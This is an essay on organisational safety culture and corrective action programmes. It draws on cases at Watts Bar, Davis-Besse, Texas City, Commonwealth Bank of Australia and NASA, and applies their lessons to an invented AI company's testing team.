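On 11 November 2015, operators were starting up a reactor at Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. Staff outside the control room urged the shift manager to keep heating the reactor to stay on schedule, although the usual system for drawing off surplus water was out of service. His operators warned him that the backup would be inadequate, but he went ahead. Over the next 80 minutes, the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure, rose from about 45 to 79 per cent before operators regained control. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*, nobody recorded the loss of control in the log.

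The NRC heard about the startup later that month and began interviewing staff in December. The shift manager told investigators that nobody had raised concerns. On 4 January 2016, somebody complained to TVA's inspector general about a chilled or hostile environment in the operations department. The inspector general's office investigated and passed what it learned to the NRC, according to its *Request for Final Action* (2017).

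The chilling-effect letter, the NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), followed on 23 March. The regulator concluded that operators feared retaliation and did not believe that managers were addressing their concerns. It had not identified any serious safety violation at that point. It also told TVA that managers had missed earlier signs of the problem in reports to the corrective action programme and the employee concerns office. TVA was already under a legal order over similar past problems.

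The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan, and asked it to describe or evaluate:

1. immediate steps to keep performance acceptable while a deeper assessment went on;
2. how people independent of the operations department would carry out that assessment;
3. how well the measures under the earlier legal order had worked;
4. how TVA would find out whether other departments had the same problem;
5. the corrective actions, and how TVA would measure their effect;
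6. how it would deal with the past performance of its corrective action programme and concerns office.

The question about other departments was worth asking. That summer NRC staff met 136 workers in 17 focus groups and found wider problems, some outside operations, according to a news report reposted on a blog as *Junk Watts Bar Substantial Safety* (2016). In *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2017) read the inspector general's report of April 2017 as evidence that TVA had not restored a proper culture 13 months after the letter. After mediation with the NRC in June 2017, TVA agreed to an extensive list of corrective actions, which the NRC made binding in a new order (Southeast Compact Commission, *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*). In December 2019 inspectors wrote that the plant "continued to make progress", which suggests the work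 was unfinished.

The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020), not issued until five years after the startup, proposed fines of $903,471 and described a "substantial safety culture issue" at the plant in 2015 and 2016. Many operators had reported that senior managers expected them to show that an operation was unsafe or against procedure before they could stop or delay it, which meant that an operator with a doubt but no proof had to carry on.

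TVA contested much of the case. It argued that the instructions it had broken, such as to stop when unsure, were statements about safety culture that the NRC could not enforce. The NRC replied that TVA had written them into a procedure it was legally bound to follow. The NRC upheld that violation but imposed no fine for it. It also found too little evidence of deliberate misconduct for most of the other violations. The NRC's *2020 Reactor Actions* dates the revised decision to 23 July 2021. The only proposed fine that remained was $303,471 for the shift manager's inaccurate account to investigators, a violation TVA had not disputed.

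In a related case, the NRC proposed in August 2020 to fine TVA $606,942 for retaliating against two employees, one of them at another plant, who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021) decided three of the four alleged violations in TVA's favour, and the NRC then withdrew the whole action, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*, an account from TVA's own lawyers. But after speaking up, one employee had resigned while on paid leave and TVA had dismissed the other, so their colleagues may still have concluded that raising concerns was risky.

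The letter came out a little over four months after the startup, while the fines took more than five and a half years to settle. The letter required only good grounds to believe that people were afraid, but most of the proposed fines required proof of individuals' intent. A company that waits for proof of retaliation before acting on a survey result is applying the standard used for the fines, when the lower standard used for the letter would be enough.

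### Protecting people before anyone knows the cause

In its letter to TVA, the NRC asked for immediate steps, then an in-depth assessment. Immediate steps limit the harm that silence could do over the next few weeks, whatever its cause, while the assessment finds the cause so that somebody can remove it. If managers treat the two as one task, they either leave people exposed for months while investigators work or rush out a remedy for a cause they have guessed.

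Managers at Texas City guessed at a remedy. At a meeting in November 2004 they showed supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work" and photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. Two of the major accidents in 2004 had involved process safety failures, but the actions the managers set out emphasised following work rules. Two months later Telos reported that staff blamed production pressure, understaffing and poor equipment, which stricter rule-following would not fix.

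In the invented company described earlier, 14 of 40 testers would not raise a concern that might delay a launch. Learning why would take weeks of interviews. In the meantime, the company could have somebody outside the team's chain of command ask each tester privately about doubts over the next launch. It could also require a senior lawyer to approve any dismissal or demotion in the team, and it could recheck the tests that the team finished under the most time pressure. The company can take these steps without assuming that the manager has done anything wrong, and it can drop them all if the alarm turns out to be false.

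Delaying a launch is harder to justify, because it is expensive and a survey rarely identifies a fault in a particular model. A reasonable test is whether the launch decision relies on what the frightened team reports. If executives rely on these testers to confirm that a model is safe, and a third of the testers would keep quiet about a problem, the executives have less assurance than they think. They could launch once somebody else has repeated the most important tests. If the low score comes from a team that has nothing to do with the launch, a delay would achieve little.

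Immediate steps need an end date or a condition for lifting them. Otherwise they may become the whole response. Private conversations with the testers, for example, would make the next launch safer but would not remove whatever made the testers afraid.

### Fixed rules and discretion

Managers who know that the threshold is 70 per cent will aim to score just above it. They can coach staff, discourage critics from responding, or focus on a team at 68 per cent and ignore one at 40.

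The Texas City refinery shows how hard it is to tell gaming from real effort. In 2002 it closed 95 per cent of its process-safety actions. BP removed this figure from its bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79 per cent, against a target of 90. The site's process-safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. The bonus may have made people do necessary work, which they stopped doing when they were no longer paid for it, or it may have made them tick off unfinished work, which would fit the box-ticking that Telos found. Someone would have to inspect the actions marked as closed to find out which, because the percentages would be the same in both cases.

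Using discretion instead of a fixed threshold prevents people from aiming for a particular score. It also lets the organisation consider why a score fell. A team's score might drop because the company has just announced layoffs, or because a new manager has encouraged people to be frank.

But discretion leaves the decision with people who may prefer not to act, and managers nearly always have a more favourable figure to cite. BP's executives had figures showing falling injury rates in the same months that they had the Telos report and a warning in a business plan that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". They don't seem to have hidden anything, but they gave most weight to the measure they were used to.

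Acting slowly on a real warning can do far more harm than looking into a false one, so it is better to have a fixed rule for when an examination starts and leave discretion for what follows. Managers have little reason to game a trigger if little depends on it, so the company should keep triggers out of decisions about pay and discipline and make the first response a set of conversations. It should also treat an unusually low response rate as a trigger, so that managers gain nothing by keeping critics away from the survey.

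Some exceptions will still be needed, and the NRC's manual has a workable procedure for them. NRC staff normally choose from a fixed range of actions for each column of plant performance. A regional administrator who wants to go outside that range must request a deviation, which the agency's most senior staff official must approve and report to the commissioners. An AI developer could let an executive set aside a trigger on similar terms, with written reasons sent to the board and a date for reviewing the decision.

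Adding a response should be much easier than cancelling one. Officials sent the Watts Bar letter because they judged that complaints and interviews justified it, not because the findings had reached a set number. Whoever handles survey results should be equally free to open an examination, even when every score is above the threshold.

Under such a rule, BP's executives could still have decided to take no action at Texas City. But they would have had to tell the board, in writing, that fewer minor injuries outweighed what the consultants called "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Anyone on the board who understood process safety could then have told them they were relying on the wrong measure.

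## How a corrective action is assigned, tracked and closed

After assessors find the cause of a bad survey result, someone has to fix it, usually while also doing their ordinary job and preparing for a launch or a restart. The work tends to stall under that pressure, so hazardous industries use corrective action programmes to keep it moving. American nuclear plants have run these programmes for decades because federal rules require them to correct the problems they find.

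### What American nuclear rules require

The NRC requires nuclear plants to make sure that "conditions adverse to quality" are "promptly identified and corrected". This requirement is in Criterion XVI, one of 18 quality-assurance criteria in Appendix B to 10 CFR 50, the part of the federal code on licensing nuclear plants. Its examples of such conditions include failures, malfunctions, defective equipment and departures from a specification.

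For a significant condition, the plant must also find the cause and act to "preclude repetition", then document the condition, the cause and the action and report them to appropriate levels of management. For example, an electrician who finds a loose cable in an unimportant circuit can just tighten it, but if the loose cable disabled a safety system, the plant has to find out why it was loose and make sure it doesn't happen again.

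Criterion XVI is only three sentences long. It doesn't define "promptly" in days or mention named owners, extensions or later checks that a repair worked, so plants cover those in their own procedures. The current rule for storing spent nuclear fuel, in eCFR's *Corrective action*, has almost the same wording.

Cultural problems do not fit this scheme well. The examples in Criterion XVI are faults in equipment and work, and a reluctance to speak up is hard to describe as either. Staff may still report signs of it. At Watts Bar, the corrective action programme had received reports that pointed to a chilled work environment, and managers missed them.

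### One finding from report to closure

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant finds that a backup cooling pump won't start, although the log shows it passed its monthly test two days ago. Plants differ in their terms and deadlines, but most would handle the finding roughly as follows.

The technician files a report before her shift ends. In What is Nuclear's *Conditions Adverse to Quality*, an unofficial model of such a programme, anyone who believes a condition is adverse to quality should report it, and a quality team judges its significance, so the technician only has to describe what she saw. The shift manager reads her report at once and decides whether the plant can safely keep running without the pump.

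The next morning, managers from several departments screen the report, which means ranking it by significance. They rank the pump problem as significant because a safety system was unavailable and the log was wrong about it. The ranking determines how hard anyone will look for the cause. If the managers had treated the problem as just a worn switch, an electrician would have replaced the switch that afternoon and nobody would have asked about the log.

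As an interim measure, the managers assign a second person to watch every test of safety equipment, and order a repeat of the past month's tests.

An investigator then looks for the cause. A worn switch did stop the pump, but the log was wrong because another technician had signed for a test he never ran. If she stopped there, she would probably recommend disciplining him, but she asks why he signed and learns that the schedule listed six tests for a shift with time for four. A planner had shortened the testing period to bring a restart forward, and supervisors had complained the last time somebody left tests unfinished. She checks other shifts and finds two more signatures for tests nobody ran.

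Replacing the switch takes a day. To remove the cause of the false signature, the plant adopts a new rule that planners may not shorten a testing period without written consent from the head of testing. The plant names the scheduling manager as the owner of this action because planners report to her. The quality department could have written the same rule, but it has no authority to make planners follow it. The scheduling manager has 90 days to complete the action.

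On day 80 she asks for 30 more days because the scheduling software needs changing. Her superior has to approve the extension, since deadlines would mean very little if owners could extend their own. The superior asks why the work is late and whether the second observers can carry on for another month. A further request would go to the head of the plant.

To close the action, the owner submits the new rule and a month of schedules showing that planners followed it. Somebody outside her department then checks them. An email announcing the rule would not be enough, nor would a pending request for new software.

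In the effectiveness review six months later, a reviewer compares the signed test records with the meters that count each pump's running hours. If a signature has no matching run, the rule has not worked and the plant reopens the finding.

### Davis-Besse

A plant can have such a programme and still fail to act on what its staff record. On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel's lid when the nozzle tipped to one side. They examined the surrounding steel and found a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the cavity went through all 6.63 inches (17 cm) of the lid's carbon steel.

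Only a stainless-steel lining about 9.5 mm thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining was not designed to do this, and the reactor would have lost coolant if the lining had failed, according to the NRC. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's report, attributes the discovery of the damage to chance.

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When water leaks out, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. In tests, boric acid solutions corroded carbon steel at around four inches a year. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), told the NRC that the corrosion had probably gone on for several years before anyone recognised it.

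People had seen the acid, though. The task force's report includes a picture of deposits on the lid during a refuelling shutdown in April 2000. The NRC and the industry thought such deposits needed attention but did not consider them a significant safety concern, because they expected leaks to leave dry crystals, which do little damage. This was a failure of screening that the plant's earlier experience should have corrected. According to the task force, Davis-Besse staff had known about a boric acid leak at least twice before and had put off assessing or repairing the damage because they assumed corrosion would be negligible.

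In *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), the operator, FENOC, named its own corrective action programme as one of four root causes, along with management oversight, technical rigour and compliance with the plant's own programmes. The company's *Root Cause Analysis Report* lists two management issues that are easy to recognise in other organisations. The plant had deferred a modification that would have improved access to the lid, and managers needed to recognise when related problems called for a joint review. Several reports of acid on a lid over the years suggest a leak, even if each one looks like a cleaning job.

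Davis-Besse also received an extension shortly before the discovery. In 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC recommended that the most susceptible plants inspect theirs by 31 December. FENOC wanted to wait until its planned spring shutdown. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a date of 16 February on condition that FENOC took interim measures and inspected every nozzle. The interim measures were meant to make a nozzle failure less likely, and were not designed to protect the lid because nobody knew it was damaged.

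The trade magazine EHS Today reports that every employee afterwards received half a day of training on boric acid. Training was a reasonable way to address ignorance about corrosion, but it could not have dealt with deferred work or weak oversight. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had addressed the organisational problems. The NRC also had to correct its own work. Its task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

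### Why culture findings are harder to close

The owner of a corrective action meant to reduce fear of raising concerns can't test it on completion, the way an electrician can start a pump to test a new switch. People who have kept quiet will wait to see what happens to the next colleague who raises a concern, and nobody can schedule that. Until it happens, the owner can show that a rule has changed but not that anyone believes in it.

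A failed corrective action is also harder to notice when the problem is cultural rather than mechanical. A pump that breaks down again produces another report, but staff who are still frightened file fewer reports, and a manager can easily take the low number as proof that the action worked.

Choosing an owner for the action is also difficult, because the managers with enough authority to change a team's schedules or promotions are often the ones whose decisions frightened the team. A human resources officer doesn't have that conflict of interest but can't move a launch date. The best owner is usually the manager's superior, as long as somebody else decides whether to close the action.

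Confidentiality limits what the corrective-action record can include. It helps if many people at a plant can read an entry about a pump, but an entry about fear in a team of ten could reveal who spoke to the assessors. The evidence for such a finding therefore has to stay in a restricted file, and most readers of the record must accept the finding without seeing that evidence.

These difficulties make it tempting to close a culture finding when the planned activity is over, because it is easier to document that a workshop took place than that staff are less afraid.

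### California's refinery rule

California set deadlines for acting on culture findings at its oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to the CSB, a vapour cloud engulfed nineteen employees, who narrowly avoided serious injury, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

California requires refineries to assess their process safety culture under Title 8, section 5189.1 of its regulations, reproduced in the Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*. The assessment must cover the hazard reporting system, the employer's response to reports, procedures to stop incentive schemes from discouraging reports, and the priority given to process safety during emergencies and other upsets.

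| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First assessment and written report | 18 months after the rule took effect on 1 October 2017 |
| Later assessments | At least every five years |
| Report on methods, findings and recommendations | 90 days after the assessment |
| Sharing the report with staff, their representatives and contractors | 60 days after completion |
| Contractors passing it on to their own staff | 14 days after receiving it |
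| Carrying out corrective actions | 24 months after the report |
| Interim assessment of whether each action worked | Three years after the report |
| Changing actions that did not work | No more than six months |

The assessment team must include at least one employee representative and one person who knows refinery operations, and it must consult someone with expertise in assessing process safety culture. Employees have a right to take part in every phase, and unions may choose which employees do. The refinery manager or a designee signs every assessment report, action plan and interim assessment, so a manager who has signed one would find it hard to claim later not to have known what it said.

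The interim assessment is the most useful of these requirements, because the team has to examine both whether the refinery carried out each action and whether the action worked. But the timetable is so slow that a refinery could leave an ineffective action unchanged for three and a half years after the report without missing a deadline. Washington State has a similar rule, with the same 18-month and five-year intervals, in the Washington Administrative Code's *Process safety culture assessment*.

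In Contra Costa County, where the Richmond refinery stands, local requirements also set a five-year interval for assessments, according to Contra Costa Health's *Safety Culture Assessments* (2024). The county's checklist calls for improvements to start within three months of the report being presented. Contra Costa Health says sites must also set goals for changing attitudes and behaviour, and measure whether the plan is achieving them.

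One subsection of the state's rule requires refineries to run a corrective action programme for technical hazard reviews, audits and incident investigations but, oddly, not for culture assessments. For each accepted recommendation, the employer must name a person responsible and set a completion date. It must formally review any change of date and, if the work will be late, protect staff in the meantime. It may reject a recommendation only on limited grounds, such as infeasibility, which it can't base on cost alone.

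Incident investigations are on the list, and investigators must look for deficiencies in safety culture. A refinery therefore has to name an owner for a culture problem found after an explosion, but not for the same problem if its own assessment finds it beforehand. The subsection on corrective action programmes requires proof that a technical action is complete, but not a later review of whether it worked. A company borrowing from the rule should take the named owners from that subsection and the effectiveness check from the part on culture assessments.

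The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, sued over this rule, and the state proposed changes in response, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. In September 2026 the state's standards board unanimously rejected the changes, so the 2017 requirements still apply, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026). In August 2026 state lawmakers were also considering a bill to put several worker protections into statute, including the right to report hazards anonymously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026).

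A refinery that has operated since 2017 should have finished its second culture assessment by about April 2024. The rule doesn't require refineries to publish the results, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the actions worked.

### Weak and strong actions

The California rule also ranks ways of controlling a physical hazard, with eliminating the hazard first and procedural safeguards, such as policies and training, last. The ranking covers hazards such as chemicals and pressure, and nobody appears to have tested it on fear of speaking up. It is still a helpful guide, because a reminder works only if people remember it and dare to act on it when a deadline is close.

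For this reason, "remind staff that concerns are welcome" is a weak action, and so is "hold training on speaking up", unless people had stayed silent because they didn't know where to take a concern. A simple way to check an action is to imagine it was already in force on the day somebody kept quiet, and ask whether that person would have spoken up. The testers in the invented example knew how to report a problem, but they had also seen what happened to the last person who delayed a launch, and an hour of training would not have made them forget it.

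Changing who can stop work is a much stronger corrective action. California's rule lets any refinery employee or contractor refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious physical harm. Anyone may also recommend shutting down a process, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit can shut it down. The refinery must document each recommendation and each shutdown. At Watts Bar, by contrast, many operators said managers expected them to show that an operation was unsafe before they could delay it. An AI developer could let any tester pause a launch for two days because of a doubt alone, while an executive with no stake in the launch date investigates.

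Promotion decisions also show staff what a company rewards. If it always promotes people who hit launch dates and never those who question them, employees will conclude that questioning a launch date won't help their careers, even if the company's values statement encourages it. A stronger action would have a panel from outside the launch team decide testers' promotions and demotions, and require it to consider how each candidate handled bad news.

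Schedules create pressure even when no one has behaved badly. When training a model takes two weeks longer than planned and the launch date doesn't change, the company usually shortens testing by two weeks. It could set a minimum testing period that starts when the model is ready, so that a delay in training also delays the launch.

Strong actions take more effort and can still fail. Testers who have the power to pause a launch may never use it if their colleagues treat the first person who does as a nuisance. A manager who loses control of promotions can still punish someone by giving them dull work. Weak actions, such as announcing a new rule or training people to use it, take less time and effort, and they are reasonable once the rule is in place.

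### Two records of the same finding

The records below show a bad and a good way for the invented AI company to write up its response to the testing team's survey result. Each record covers a single action. In the good version, the company would address the manager's bonus in a second record with its own owner.

| Field | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Some testers feel uncomfortable raising concerns. | In the January 2027 survey, 14 of 40 testers would not raise a concern that might delay a launch (35%, against 10% across the company). |
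| Significance | Medium | High, because executives rely on this team's reports when they decide on launches. |
| Interim measure | Managers will be mindful of the issue. | From 1 February, a person outside the team's chain of command privately asks each tester about doubts before every launch. |
| Cause | Poor communication | Testers believe a colleague lost her position as team lead for delaying a launch. The manager who decided on delays had a bonus tied to the launch date. |
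| Action | Remind staff that the company values openness, and hold a training session. | Any tester may pause a launch for two days. The chief risk officer, whose pay does not depend on launch dates, decides what happens next. |
| Owner | Testing leads and human resources | Ana Ruiz, chief operating officer |
| Due date | Second half of the year | 30 April 2027 |
| Extension | As needed | One, of up to 30 days, if the board's risk committee approves written reasons. The interim measure continues. |
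| Closure evidence | Slides and attendance list | The signed launch procedure, and a trial run in which a tester's request reaches the chief risk officer. Internal audit checks both. |
| Effectiveness review | None planned | By 31 October 2027, internal audit checks how every pause request ended and what happened to the person who made it. It also repeats the survey question. The target is no more than 4 of 40 testers holding back. If the action fails, the company reopens the finding. |

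The company would probably complete the action in the bad record on time. Everyone would attend the session, and the system would show the action as finished, with evidence attached. The testers would have seen the company respond to their survey answers with a presentation, but nothing else would have changed for them.

The action in the good record could fail, and the company would find out if it did. But if no tester has asked for a pause by October, the launches may have raised no doubts or the testers may still be afraid to ask, so the reviewer would have to interview some of them. The record also leaves out who told the assessors about the demotion.

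### Measuring the programme

A large organisation can have hundreds of actions open at once, so senior managers tend to watch summary figures, most often the closure rate, which is the number of actions closed divided by the number assigned. BP's Texas City refinery closed 95 per cent of its process-safety actions in 2002. Suppose the AI company reports closing 95 of its 100 actions.

| Significance | Assigned | Closed | Closure rate |
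|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Medium | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| Low | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Most of the 95 closed actions were minor, such as updating a web page or adding a slide to an induction course. The four open actions of high significance would change who decides on delays, how managers earn bonuses, how the company reviews demotions and how long testing lasts. If the company assigned and closed another 100 minor actions, its closure rate would rise to 97.5 per cent without any progress on those four.

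Four other measures make this easier to see. In the example, the four important actions have each been extended three times, and they come from findings that are 400, 430, 460 and 520 days old. The open action of medium significance has not been extended and comes from a finding that is 40 days old.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share overdue | Open actions past their due date, divided by all open actions | 0% by the current dates, 80% by the original ones |
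| Median age | The middle value when open actions are listed by days since somebody reported the problem | 430 days |
| Number of extensions | Extensions granted, divided by open actions | 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 |
| Repeat findings | New findings with the same cause as a closed one, divided by all new findings | 5 of 20, or 25% |

The share of corrective actions that are overdue is the easiest measure to manipulate, because a late action stops counting as overdue once its deadline is extended. Companies should keep the original deadline on record and use it to calculate the share. They should also measure an action's age from the day somebody reported the problem, since an action that took a year to assign would otherwise look new.

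The median age of open actions can rise when staff close a newer one. If they close the 40-day-old action next week, the median for the remaining four rises to 445 days. A count of extensions misses any action that its owner cancels and reopens under a new number.

The number of repeat findings is the closest measure of whether corrective actions work, but it depends on how staff label causes. Almost every finding counts as a repeat under a label as broad as "communication", while very narrow labels produce no repeats because they make fear in one testing team seem unrelated to fear in the next. Somebody therefore has to read the findings side by side, as managers at Davis-Besse needed to do with their reports of boric acid.

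For the few highly significant actions, the board can read a one-page list of each action's owner, original due date and extensions instead of a summary figure. It can then ask the owners of late actions to explain the delay.

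## How organisations check that the repair worked

After closing a corrective action, an organisation still has to find out whether people did the work, whether they behave differently as a result, and whether the danger has fallen. Good evidence on one of these questions may not answer the other two.

At the invented AI company, the signed procedure and trial run show that the two-day pause rule exists. The later review of pause requests, together with what testers say in launch meetings, shows whether behaviour has changed. Changes in risk are the hardest to judge. The company could count faults found after a launch that someone inside had suspected beforehand, but with four launches a year it would need several years to see a pattern.

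Organisations can easily skip even the simplest check, which is whether anyone did the work. At Bendigo and Adelaide Bank in Australia, staff logged findings about weak passwords and missing login protections in a tracking tool, and nobody passed them on to management. In March 2023 attackers broke in and customers lost A$140,110, according to Mondaq's *APRA Targets Cyber Governance Failures*. The regulator is now seeking more than A$8 million in penalties.

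### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, has left an unusually full public record of its attempt to repair its culture. In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, announced an inquiry into the bank. The bank had mis-sold credit card insurance and charged for financial advice it never gave, and it was facing legal action over breaches of money-laundering rules.

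*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) drew on more than 90 interviews, over 10,000 documents and a staff survey with about 6,000 replies. It concluded that the bank's financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", especially to risks such as misconduct and breaches of the rules.

The bank had more trouble resolving issues than getting staff to raise them. It had run a campaign called SpeakUP since 2014, and staff told the panel they felt safe raising issues. But relatively few thought their colleagues were good at dealing with issues before they became serious. The bank repeatedly extended deadlines and marked issues as resolved, then reopened them later. It could still have scored well on a survey that asked only whether staff felt comfortable raising concerns.

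The panel also had reason to doubt that the bank would finish a repair. In 2010 the bank had started clarifying who was responsible for which risks, and it was still working on this in 2018.

### How the bank and its reviewer closed each item

The panel made 35 recommendations. The bank accepted them all and gave APRA an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that the regulator can enforce in court. Under the terms Commonwealth Bank (2018) announced, the bank had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA that included a timeline and an accountable executive for each action. It also had to appoint an APRA-approved independent reviewer to report every three months.

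The reviewer was Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM. Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s Remedial Action Plan* (2021), the last of its 13 reports, describes how the bank divided the recommendations into 45 parts and, eventually, 177 milestones. Staff designed each change, introduced it, and then embedded it, which meant showing that it worked in practice and could last. Every recommendation had a written "target state", describing how the bank would operate once it had dealt with the problem. Most of the accountable executives sat on the board or in the top management team, and their pay depended partly on delivery.

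When a milestone was ready, the manager running the work and the accountable executive both signed it off and sent Promontory the evidence, which ranged from a dozen pages to more than a thousand. Promontory queried most of the designs before accepting them. It also interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and tested some systems. In one test, it found that the bank's main risk database contained poor-quality data.

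The bank had to prove that it had reached the target state before it could close an embedding milestone, and later prove that it had stayed there before it could close the whole recommendation. Few corrective action programmes require this second proof, but it would work well for culture findings at an AI developer.

| Date | What happened | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2018 | APRA published the inquiry's report and added A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement | Weak governance, accountability and culture |
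| 29 June 2018 | APRA approved the plan | The bank had set out a response to all 35 recommendations |
| 20 November 2020 | APRA halved the add-on to A$500 million | Significant progress, which APRA had checked itself |
| 30 September 2021 | Promontory closed the last recommendations | It judged every milestone complete and effective |
| 30 September 2022 | APRA removed the remaining A$500 million | The bank had finished the plan, and APRA had checked that the changes were lasting |

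The bank published all of Promontory's reports, though not always promptly. It released the seventh, dated April 2020, with the eighth that August. By the end of June, the bank had submitted 139 of the then 176 milestones, and Promontory had closed 116 and was still assessing the other 23, according to Commonwealth Bank (2020).

The 100 per cent completion rate in September 2021 left out some planned minimum standards, which the bank had moved into ordinary operations during the pandemic to finish later. Promontory called the postponed work "material". Some recommendations also hadn't yet been through the annual pay round or audit that would show whether the changes had lasted. The bank carried this work into a transition period that ended in July 2022. APRA was therefore right to keep half of the add-on in place for another year.

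### Why the add-on changed incentives

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money available to absorb losses. With an add-on, the bank keeps the money, unlike with a fine, but must hold it in reserve when it could have used it to support more lending or returned it to shareholders. If tying up A$1 billion costs shareholders 5 per cent a year, that is A$50 million a year, or about A$4 million for every month of delay. Commonwealth Bank (2020) reported that the first reduction in its add-on raised its core capital ratio by 0.17 percentage points.

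Once a company has paid a fine, it has no further financial reason to fix the problem, except to avoid another fine. With a capital add-on, it saves money by fixing the problem sooner. APRA (2018) said the add-on would stay until the bank had addressed the recommendations to the regulator's satisfaction, so the bank could not save money just by claiming to have finished. If an executive had closed an issue early to improve a monthly report, it would have been sent back.

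The add-on also gave the bank a reason to focus on what the verifier would accept. Promontory found that the bank's early plans for sustaining its changes focused too much on process and too little on outcomes. The bank also left some of the hardest work until late, including dividing responsibility for risk, which left little time to show that it would last. Once APRA had removed the final A$500 million of the add-on, a relapse no longer carried an automatic penalty.

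APRA used the same measure at three other large banks. National Australia Bank received a A$500 million add-on in July 2019 because of weaknesses identified in its self-assessment, one of 36 that APRA had requested after the inquiry, according to FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB’s operational risk capital add-on*. If a candid self-assessment can add A$500 million to a bank's capital requirement, other banks' lawyers will want to soften theirs. A regulator could weaken that incentive by imposing a larger add-on for a weakness it finds itself than for one a company reports.

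No one can say how much of the change at the Commonwealth Bank was due to the add-on, because the bank also had a new chief executive, five new directors on a board of 11 and pay tied to results. It had also suffered considerable public humiliation, which Promontory thought had helped staff move from denial to acceptance.

### What is known about the bank's culture

Promontory could verify that the bank had rewritten its committee charters and changed its pay rules. It was also confident that senior executives' behaviour had changed, because its staff had watched them challenge each other in meetings. However, people may do this more than usual when they know a reviewer is present. Staff surveys during the programme were generally positive but showed less change at middle and lower levels, where most of the bank's roughly 50,000 employees work.

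Promontory proposed judging the new culture by what happens when things go wrong, because a bank of that size is certain to have some breaches. It suggested asking whether breaches become fewer and less severe, and whether the bank detects and corrects them sooner, penalises those responsible appropriately, and compensates harmed customers faster. The bank can measure all of these, and they come much closer than a count of milestones to showing that risk has fallen.

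Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (January 2026) concluded that the improvements had lasted. The bank had voluntarily commissioned the review from Promontory, which had already judged the original work a success. Promontory relied on information from the bank, several weeks of meetings with its representatives and observation of several risk committees. The published summary gives no figures for breaches, detection times or compensation, but it warns that financial success could again weaken the management of these risks.

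In November 2026 Australia's securities regulator sued Commonwealth Bank for allegedly overcharging about 42,000 customers, according to Australasian Lawyer's *ASIC sues Commonwealth Bank over alleged undisclosed banking fees* (2026). The allegation is unproven. Even if it is true, what it shows about the repair depends on when the overcharging took place, how soon staff noticed it and what managers did once they knew.

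### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried to measure cultural change much more quickly. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew. Foam from the fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. Engineers had wanted images to assess the damage, but managers had not obtained them. The official investigators concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

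Early in 2004 NASA hired the consultancy Behavioral Science Technology, which surveyed and interviewed NASA's staff. The consultants reported that staff were strongly committed to safety in principle but did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. They then began coaching managers, giving them feedback from colleagues, and training them to listen and make decisions better. Later that year they repeated the survey in parts of NASA where this work had started, and reported that scores had improved.

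There are several reasons to be cautious about that improvement. Only months had passed, so most respondents would not have seen how managers treated a serious concern under pressure to launch. Staff also knew that NASA wanted the programme to succeed. The consultants were evaluating their own work, as BP's monitor did to some extent when he judged progress on advice he had helped to write.

In July 2005 the shuttle flew again and shed another large piece of foam, which missed the spacecraft. NASA suspended flights for a year. The foam loss doesn't prove that the culture programme had failed, because engineers who speak freely can still make technical mistakes. But in August, seven members of the independent group that had monitored preparations for the flight published a separate statement criticising NASA's leaders for some of the same habits that investigators had blamed for the accident.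 They had watched managers make decisions for two years, so I would give their account more weight than a few months' rise in survey scores.

### Trials in health care

Neither NASA nor the Commonwealth Bank had a comparison group, so nobody knows how much would have changed without the programme. Health-care researchers have run a few controlled studies. *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy* (Weaver et al., 2013) reviewed 33 studies of team training, visits by executives and programmes based in single hospital units. Most reported some improvement, but most only compared the same units before and after, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. *Strategies for improving patient safety culture in hospitals* (Morello et al., 2013) found only one randomised trial among 21 studies, and some evidence in favour of executive visits and unit-based programmes.

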